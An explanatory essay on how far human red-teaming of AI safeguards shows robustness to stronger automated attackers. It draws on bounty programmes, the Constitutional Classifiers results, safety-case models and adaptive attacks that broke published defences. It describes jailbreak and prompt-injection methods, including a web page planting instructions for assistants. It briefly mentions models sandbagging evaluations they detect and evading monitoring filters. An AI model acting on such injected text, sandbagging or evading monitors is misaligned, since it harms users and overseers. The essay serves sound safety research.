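# What surviving human red-teaming shows about robustness to stronger optimizers

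## What red-teaming tests and what a certificate would have to say

Developers of large AI models use safeguards, also called defences, to stop a system from doing things they have forbidden. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, which learns in training to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a classifier, a second model that reads the user's input or the first model's output and blocks what it scores as harmful. Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a defence fail in order to find its weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Unlike a fixed list of test questions, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing.

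These tests influence decisions about release. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical evidence. Some developers report that skilled people attacked a system for thousands of hours without success. Programs and AI models can now attack systems too, and some search for attacks longer or better than people do. Researchers disagree about how much surviving human attacks shows about robustness to these attackers.

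### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a request typed in an odd mix of capital and lowercase letters, which can get an answer from a model that would refuse the same words typed normally. The safeguard described in the post is a pair of classifiers trained on written rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

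Suppose the maker of a kitchen assistant has forbidden it to discuss desserts. A user who gets a brownie recipe out of it by typing in odd capitals has found a jailbreak. If the same trick also works for cakes, custards and ice cream, it is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most forbidden requests in a domain. Developers worry most about this kind, because one lucky answer is of little use to a non-expert attempting a dangerous technical process. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind Anthropic's post, that such a process takes many steps, and that a non-expert, who cannot check the answers, needs reliable and detailed help with the great majority of them.

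In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a hotel might add a line in tiny print to its web page telling any AI assistant to recommend that hotel. When a traveller asks an assistant to compare prices, the assistant reads the page and obeys. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call this an indirect prompt injection. The user is the victim here, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. In the direct form, a user types the text into the chat to override the developer's instructions.

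### How a human red-teaming exercise runs

Sharma and colleagues ran their red-teaming exercise through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, in which outsiders earn money for reporting security flaws. About 800 people applied, and the organisers invited 405 based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. They estimate that 183 became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants included university professors, professional testers and motivated newcomers.

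Participants tried to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers had picked questions whose answers would not be hazardous. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions the participant had got the system to answer. Participants received a description of the system's architecture. For most of the programme they could also resubmit once, after learning which of their answers had passed.

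A language model graded the answers, since nobody could grade thousands of long technical answers by hand. The organisers first put the questions to a model without safety training and used its answers to write a rubric, a list of the points that a useful reply would contain. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of that model's average reply, and a universal jailbreak had to reach that mark on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring participants had mostly exploited the rubric, for example with very long replies that picked up points because of their length.

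Red-teaming exercises differ in what they count as a break. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up, used eight questions and recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got answers to more than five of them. The research nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). By that proportion, an attack that unlocks eight questions out of ten is a universal jailbreak, but the programme Sharma and colleagues ran would have recorded it as a partial success. Readers therefore learn little from "no universal jailbreak found" unless they know the threshold.

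### What the attacker can see, and how testers count success

A threat model specifies who the attacker is and what access, budget and aim they have. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, lists what a defender might give an attacker or withhold: the model's architecture and weights, its training algorithm and data, details of any randomness in its operation, and query access. It argues that a compelling threat model grants at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

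Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort access into three levels:

- **Outputs only.** The attacker sends inputs and reads the replies, as any customer can.
- **Scores.** The attacker also sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. A bare refusal gives no hint whether the attempt came close; a score does.
- **Weights.** The attacker holds the numbers that make up the trained model and can calculate how a change to the input would shift the output.

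Someone with the weights can also mount a tampering attack, which changes the weights or the model's internal activations rather than its inputs. Actual exercises often fall between the levels. The bounty hunters whom Sharma and colleagues recruited saw only outputs, but they learned more from the graders' feedback than a criminal normally would. Wallace and colleagues let their attacking model alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, limited its queries, and often showed it the probabilities.

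Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the defence. A static attack comes from a fixed list. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues regard only adaptive testing as a serious measure of robustness, because a developer can easily block a list of well-known attacks.

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this is normally the share of goals that the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that succeeded, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. If a request gets through once in a hundred attempts on average, a tester who tries it once has a 1% chance of recording a success, while a tester who tries it 392 times, as one published comparison did, has a 98% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues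 also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, 50 times each to one of the "safest" models in an earlier study, with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, though they note that some of the requests were hardly harmful to begin with, which inflates any such figure. Two rates are comparable only if they share a unit, and even accounts of a single system can use different ones. Wallace and colleagues report in one experiment the share of test cases with at least one success, while a chart in OpenAI's summary of the same work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), averages over all attempts.

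### What "stronger optimizer" can mean

An optimizer is any process that searches for whatever scores best on a goal. Examples include a person trying one phrasing after another, a program that mutates prompts, an attacker model in training, and the training run that shapes the defended model. An optimizer is stronger than the human testers if it finds successful attacks more often than they did, whether through more attempts, better feedback, more access or more capability. People use "stronger optimizer" for three different situations.

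In one of them, a machine chooses the inputs and the target stays unchanged. A program or model that generates attacks and uses the target's responses to improve them is called an automated red-teamer. Nasr and colleagues used programs that follow the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights, evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the mutations, and reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model on how well its attempts work. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teamer, learned by self-play, in which attacker and defender models trained against each other, so that each improvement on one side set a harder problem for the other. These attackers are strong largely because they make many attempts and use the results to improve.

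A more capable general model can also attack without special training. Its advantage would be understanding the target better or thinking of a strategy that no tester had considered. An attacker can have both special training and greater general capability, but an experiment can separate the two. Wallace and colleagues do this by comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, a general model that they only instructed to attack.

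The remaining situation needs no hostile input. Further training may weaken the defended model's tendency to refuse if refusing reduces its reward, or the model may look for a way past its monitoring filter while pursuing a task. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) described an early form of the training problem. Researchers want a model to perform well on the worst possible input, but nobody can measure that directly, so they measure performance under a known attack instead. A model may then improve against that attack while its worst-case performance stays as bad as before. Uesato and colleagues used a different family of attacks to cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero. A model acting on its own adds another difficulty because, as Kaur notes, models can strategically underperform on evaluations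 they detect.

Evidence about one of these situations may not hold for the others. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested defences that automated single-message attacks beat less than 10% of the time. People who could hold a conversation beat the same defences on more than 70% of the test behaviours. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but the same reasoning suggests that a defence that stops people may fail against a program. Prompting and training differ even more, because a tester who only types messages never changes the weights. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks through weights or fine-tuning from their framework, saying that these need a different set-up.

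### Why a success and a failure differ in weight

One working attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, without any statistics. It also sets a lower bound on the threat, because anyone with the same access and equal or greater skill could do at least as much. Chouldechova and colleagues call red-teaming in this role a kind of "existence proof".

A failed search for attacks does not prove that a system is robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, calls robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, which trying any list of attacks cannot do. According to Nasr and colleagues, an empirical test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Cunningham and colleagues give an example in a footnote. Participants in their bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one intermediate system, and no single attack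 got detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Kaur argues that the value of a failed search depends on whether it would have found a weakness that was there. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure against a model known to be weak and report how often it finds the flaw. With such a control, finding no flaw can be good evidence about attackers who resemble the testers. Any inference to attackers nobody tried needs a further argument about how they differ from the testers.

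### A sentence with four blanks

A certificate is a justified statement of the form "version ___ of this defence fails with a probability no higher than ___ against any attacker of kind ___ who spends at most ___." The table fills in the blanks, as far as possible, for Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme and for the search FAR.AI reported in July 2026. Both ended without a universal jailbreak on the systems named.

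| Blank | Sharma and colleagues | *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Prototype classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | Combinations of over 60 publicly documented techniques |
| Budget | About 3,200 to 7,400 hours in total | 1,500 attacks on each model |
| Failure probability | None stated | None stated |

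"Withstood thousands of hours" covers at most part of the third entry. It omits the version, which matters because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and was never fit for general use. When Anthropic put a system built by the same method on public trial, a team found a universal jailbreak within the week. The attackers were whoever applied and received an invitation. The population they were drawn from isn't stated, and Sharma and colleagues say they represent only a subset of potential adversaries.

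The central estimate of 4,720 hours, spread over 183 people, comes to about 26 hours each, so the total does not describe one attacker who works on the problem for months. Hours also don't translate into a budget for a program, which is measured in queries and money. FAR.AI's figures are more useful here because they include a dollar amount. Its search never succeeded on the two models, so a universal jailbreak by that method would cost more than $14,200. This lower bound applies to a list of known techniques and does not cover new ones.

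Developers leave the last blank empty more often than any other. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate. She also warns against filling the blank by counting every message as a separate trial. A hundred messages from an expert make up one trial if each is shaped by the reply to the one before.

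There are four main positions on how much it shows when a defence survives human red-teaming. Some people think that if skilled, well-paid testers attack a defence for a long time and fail, this is strong evidence that it will hold, because real attackers are mostly people too and would have less help than the testers had. Researchers with long experience of breaking published defences argue that human attacks show only the minimum threat. OpenAI and others who train attacker models prefer to test against those models, which can produce more attacks, and more varied ones, than any team of people. The most demanding position is that a defence needs guarantees that don't depend on any particular attacker, as in cryptography, where a security claim covers every attacker whose computing power stays within a stated limit.

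## The case that surviving sustained human attack is strong evidence

People who rely on human red-teaming usually claim that breaking a defence takes more time and skill than a certain kind of attacker has. They rarely claim that the defence is unbreakable. The attacker they have in mind is typically someone with little expertise and a modest budget who wants help with a weapon. If hundreds of motivated people, many of them experienced, attack a system for two months and none breaks it, such an attacker will probably fail too.

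Sharma and colleagues also gave their testers help a criminal would lack, including feedback from a grader. As Anthropic points out, a criminal could check a recipe from a model only by following it, which is much slower and harder. Developers can also watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, while testers keep their access. A prize also gives skilled people a reason to use their best ideas and report what they find.

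For most of the history of language models, people have also been the strongest attackers. In the study by Li and colleagues, human testers who could hold a conversation with the model beat defences that stopped nearly all automated attacks. Anthropic knew of no fully automated attack that could beat its classifiers from the outside until the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, announced one in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The Institute noted, though, that Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

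### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the longest public record of human attack. The "constitution" is a written list of rules on what content is permitted and forbidden. Sharma and colleagues used these rules and a model that had not been trained to refuse to generate thousands of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. They then produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also used another model to generate new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training examples.

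Two language models were trained on this material as classifiers. The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads the reply as the guarded model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. An attacker therefore has to get past both classifiers and the guarded model's own training to refuse.

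Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed by replaying a random tenth of the queries from their bounty programme. Nearly all of the protection on these queries came from the classifiers. A model without any safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that even an unguarded model often misunderstood them. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

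### The prototype test

Participants submitted 113 reports on the prototype. None reached the half-score mark on all ten questions, and nine reached it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report met that standard on more than five questions, and the most successful participant met it on six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

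Investigators traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier had worked. A criminal would still have received the answers, so the result describes the classifiers more than the whole system under attack.

Partial success may matter less than it seems. Purely as an illustration, Sharma and colleagues model a process with many steps, each of which the attacker must get right. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the rate the most successful participant achieved. If partial answers are worth nothing, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but the bounty questions varied in difficulty, with more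 than 30 reports answering the easiest and only four answering the hardest.

Sharma and colleagues had set the prototype to favour robustness over convenience, so it achieved its record while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. A system that refused everything would survive any amount of red-teaming, so hours of attack mean little unless we also know how often the system refuses ordinary requests.

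### The revised version and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that people could use. They expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, based the classifiers on a smaller model, and tested the result with rules about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts worked on the model without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the compute required rose by 23.7%.

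Only the prototype faced the thousands of hours of human attack. The revised version had so far been tested only on prompts written in advance. Some were designed to get past classifiers, but none were adjusted in response to its replies. When Sharma and colleagues replayed the bounty queries against a version built with the improved method, it did even better than the prototype, but they warned that the result might not be representative because nobody had been attacking that version.

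From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers were meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another attack borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but neither used one method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

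Two days into the demonstration, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different participants won the two prizes. Anthropic also rewarded two other participants, paying $55,000 in total.

Defenders of human red-teaming can fairly say that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real service. Participants could use an automatic grader to check quickly whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could keep attacking the same target. In ordinary use, Anthropic could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the vulnerability. Even so, a prototype that refused nearly half its traffic withstood about 4,700 hours of attack, on the central estimate, while a more usable system built by the same method was beaten within 3,700.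 Later accounts can hide this difference. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a single bounty programme for the first generation, "in which one universal jailbreak was found", and omits an earlier programme, on a different version, that ended without one.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept testing the original design and found more weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in a further bounty programme found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work. The design was vulnerable partly because the output classifier wasn't given the user's message, and a harmful answer can look innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the question and answer together.

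That made the system more robust but about 50% more expensive to run, so they added a first stage that needs less computation. In the final system this is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The model already computes these to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the two then decide together. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The table gives their results for each stage of the work. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions.

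| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of which universal | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Participants attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. This record is better than the prototype's in one important way, because the final system used little enough compute and was permissive enough for general use.

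On the previous generation, participants found about one universal jailbreak per 174,000 queries. At that rate, the 198,000 queries against the final system would produce about one, so finding none is only weak evidence that it is harder to break completely. Another reason for caution is that the version before the final one survived nearly three times as many queries in the bounty programme, and outside experts still broke it.

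Cunningham and colleagues add that an attacker who succeeds may get a worse assistant. They had Claude Opus 4 answer a set of graduate-level science questions using two methods that disguise requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. An attacker would thus spend time finding the jailbreak and then get more wrong answers. But Cunningham and colleagues infer from the gap between the two methods that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

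### How long experts need

If a safeguard is meant to make attacks harder, the natural measure is how long a skilled person takes to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The Institute describes this as about 40 times the effort and expects a novice would need far longer.

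The Institute also states that it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so none of those systems had safeguards that could stop every attacker. The 40-fold increase still supports the more limited claim, since few novices can do what a government specialist does in seven hours. The Institute argues that even imperfect safeguards can lengthen the period between developers learning that a capability is dangerous and criminals being able to use it cheaply. It calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and other institutions can prepare.

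The comparison covers only two systems, and the Institute warns that progress looks fast or slow depending on which systems and requests one chooses. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and the same model can be much easier to break on other subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the Institute's Xander Davies, the time needed to break the latest models ranges from about 30 minutes to about five hours depending on the provider. Models whose weights are public are especially hard to defend, because users can switch off the separate classifiers and cheaply train the refusals away. The Institute also found almost no relation between a model's capability and how well it resists attack. It attributes the difference mostly to how much work the developer puts into the defence, so a good record for one company's model is little evidence about another's.

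Seven hours from one specialist can achieve more than thousands of hours spread over a crowd. To judge a claim that a system survived 3,000 hours of attack in a bounty programme, a reader needs to know how many of those hours came from people as good as the Institute's testers.

### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

Hours of red-teaming don't directly measure risk, so some researchers propose that developers write a safety case to connect the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the definition from a British defence standard, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for misuse is that the model can't provide dangerous help at all. Once a model can, the case has to rest on the model's safeguards.

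*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer, following the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. The developer states which attacker and which harm the safeguards must address, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence on whether they are sufficient, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and assembles the results into an argument. The attacker in this example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

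Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of the red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of requests that person has completed against the hours spent evading the safeguards. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, the curve stays nearly flat during a long search and then rises steeply, because the remaining requests take almost no extra time.

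The developer then estimates how those hours would affect real novices. Suppose that novices make *a* attempts a year, that a successful attempt causes damage *D* on average, that *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and that *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call its uplift.

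Red-teaming enters through *p(t)*. With an unguarded assistant, a novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r/Q* days for *r* requests. The safeguards add *E(r)*, the time that it takes to get those requests past them, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose, for example, that a project needs 60 requests and a novice makes two a day, so the requests take 30 days without safeguards. If the red-team results suggest that evading the safeguards adds 45 days, the novice needs 75 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 30. If almost everyone gives up before day 75, the safeguards remove most of the added risk, even though any sufficiently patient attacker could have beaten them.

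The estimate depends on the quality of the red team. Clymer and colleagues require its members to be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, to have at least the same resources and information, and to earn large sums for succeeding. Members should not own shares in the company, since that might tempt them to do badly. The developer also shouldn't train the safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through routine fixes it would also make during deployment, because the system would otherwise learn to stop those particular people. Account bans need a separate test, since constant bans would leave the testers little time to look for jailbreaks. The developer measures how long it takes to get around a ban and adds that time to the red team's total.

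A novice can also use a jailbreak that someone more skilled has published or sold. Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the evaluation after release. The red team keeps searching for months, watches the internet for new methods and can buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a criminal might. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the limit, which left the developer time to act.

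This makes the argument much stronger than a count of hours alone, because it still holds if attackers occasionally succeed. It also depends on quantities that nobody knows well, such as how many novices try each year and how soon they give up. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can choose cautious values. The approach suits harms that take weeks and many requests, but it works badly where a few answers are enough, because the attacker may finish before the developer notices.

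### Claude Fable 5

Developers continued to cite hours of red-teaming in 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours and that outside red-teaming organisations had found none either (quoted by ITPro). Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put the total red-teaming time at thousands of hours. The testers included the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff.

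Anthropic wrote that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak for the model eventually, and that it aimed to ensure jailbreaks were either narrow or took a lot of resources. It also used monitoring, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

By then a jailbreak had led the government to act. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

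Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained an improved classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

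This account comes mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was harmless. According to the account, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If the account is right, the red-teaming claim remained true throughout, because it concerned universal jailbreaks and the Amazon researchers had found a narrow one. The government still considered the narrow one serious enough to stop a release. That disagreement was about which failures matter, so thousands more hours of testing would not have settled it.

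Anthropic has since drafted a scale that grades cybersecurity jailbreaks on how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how easily someone can turn them into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find out about them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating however well it works. A jailbreak's rating can therefore change over time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been rated severe in December 2021, when the vulnerability became public, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

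Safeguards also change after testing. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a different cyber classifier from the one testers had attacked before launch. Anthropic deliberately made the model's biology classifier very broad at launch and has since rewritten its rules to let more harmless requests through. A stricter classifier may well be harder to beat than the one that survived the original tests, but a more permissive one could be easier, and only new attacks on the current version can show whether it is.

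## The case that human attack sets only a minimum on the threat

Researchers who break defences for a living may accept a developer's testing record as accurate but think it shows only that those testers failed, since a better-equipped attacker might succeed. This view comes partly from computer security, where companies were offering prizes for breaking their products long before language models existed, and partly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended.

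### Why an unbroken system earns little trust

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, his monthly newsletter, criticised companies that offered a reward for breaking a product and then advertised that nobody had claimed it. He called the essay "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests". Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. A prize goes unclaimed if nobody able to break the system tries hard enough under the contest's rules.
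2. This can happen to a weak system as well as a strong one. The rules may hide the design, the entrants may be unskilled or all try the same things, and the experts may have better uses for their time.
3. An unclaimed prize is therefore poor evidence that the system is strong.

His example is FEAL, an encryption algorithm from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the text. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke the algorithm repeatedly, by several methods, and agreed that it was badly flawed. The contest had given entrants only the encrypted file, whereas professional analysts assume that an attacker knows the algorithm and has examples of text before and after encryption.

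Schneier also questioned adding up the hours spent on a contest. If ten people each spend 100 hours, they may all have tried the same things, and some may not be competent. He also thought prizes were too small. A good analyst cost at least $125 an hour in 1998, so $10,000 bought two weeks of work, and the analyst might still lose to someone faster. At that rate, the $15,000 top reward in Anthropic's first bounty programme would have paid for three weeks.

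He compared a contest to offering $10,000 to anyone who could steal a book from his house. If nobody does, it may be because no burglar heard about the offer, or because one got in, looked around and decided to return when there was something more valuable to take. The second possibility also applies to AI bounties, because a working universal jailbreak may be worth more to its finder than the reward.

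Some of these complaints fit AI red-teaming better than others. Anthropic's participants knew the system's architecture, received feedback and could earn money for partial successes, so their contest was much fairer than FEAL's. But the complaint about hours applies in full, because total hours don't show how many people spent their time on the same few ideas.

### Designs that work only while the optimizer is weak

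Schneier's doubts concern the people who take part. In *Robustness to Scale*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant (2018) raised a problem that would remain even with the best available testers. He suggested asking whether an AI design depends on the system's power being limited, and called designs that don't "robust to scaling up". One way to check is to imagine what would happen if the system actually maximized whatever it is optimizing for.

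Suppose a designer rewards an AI system for one thing and adds restrictions so that the best way to get the reward has a side effect the designer wants. This works while the system is too limited to find another way to get the reward. A more capable system gets around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears.

Garrabrant was writing about AI designs in general, but the argument also applies to safeguards. It assumes that a safeguard can hold merely because none of its attackers so far has been capable enough to find a way past it, and that a test with those attackers gives the same result whether or not such a way exists. If future attackers will be much more capable, then the test cannot settle whether the safeguard will hold against them.

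Garrabrant also described robustness to *relative* scale, which means that a system keeps working even when some of its parts are much more powerful than others. In his example, one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the first becomes much more capable than the second, it may find plans that exploit the second's weaknesses. A reader replied that the parts of a system will often have similar power, especially if developers train them in the same way. That may be true of self-play, but it is less likely for a model and the classifier that guards it. In *STACK*, a study of layered safeguards, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) expect most developers to use classifiers smaller than the guarded model, to keep delays and costs low.

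Garrabrant wrote that he meant to communicate the idea, not to persuade. He accepted that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and that people may have to rely on systems without much of it and be careful not to push them too far. His argument gives a reason to doubt that a safeguard will withstand stronger optimizers just because it survived human attack, but it doesn't show that any particular safeguard will fail, or how soon.

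### Defences that failed under better attacks

Researchers who hold this view can point to a long record of failures, beginning with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences against such images from one leading 2018 conference. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model.

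Seven of the defenses worked by spoiling the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to find which small change would mislead the model most. This stopped the usual attacks without removing the weakness. Researchers approximated the missing gradients and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly. Models using those six defenses without any additional protection classified between 0% and 9% of the altered images correctly.

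One of the other two defences stood up well. It used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks generated against it during training. The new attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 47%, but they did not refute its designers' claims. The designers had also run checks that can expose a bad test. For instance, an attacker who may change an image without limit should be able to fool any classifier. If an attack fails even then, the attack must be faulty, and its failures under the normal rules are only weak evidence that the defence works.

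Nasr and colleagues cite this paper and a 2020 one by Florian Tramèr and others, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, as evidence that simple variants of known attacks regularly break published defences. They argue that developers forgot this lesson when the field turned to language models, and went back to testing defences with fixed lists of old jailbreaks or with standard attack programs that had small budgets and weren't adapted to the defence.

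In October 2025 they published attacks on 12 recent defences, choosing for each the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. All the attacks followed the same cycle: propose an input, score what happens, select the most promising attempts and use them to make new ones. Budgets and set-ups differed from one kind to another:

- **Gradient methods.** Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence.
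- **Reinforcement learning.** For each test case the attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts, and it was able to read the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
- **Evolutionary search.** The attacking model stayed fixed and varied attempts from a pool of promising ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **Human attackers.** More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the target's reasoning and actions.

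The table gives the results of the automated attacks. Except for Data Sentinel, the rates are shares of test cases, not of individual attempts.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats trusted text in the prompt | 95% or more for both |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | 98% and 96% with two methods |
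| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate model to flag attacks | About 90% or more for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
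| MELON | Runs the model again with another request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, the reported rate was 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections, but the search program reached 96% on the same benchmark.

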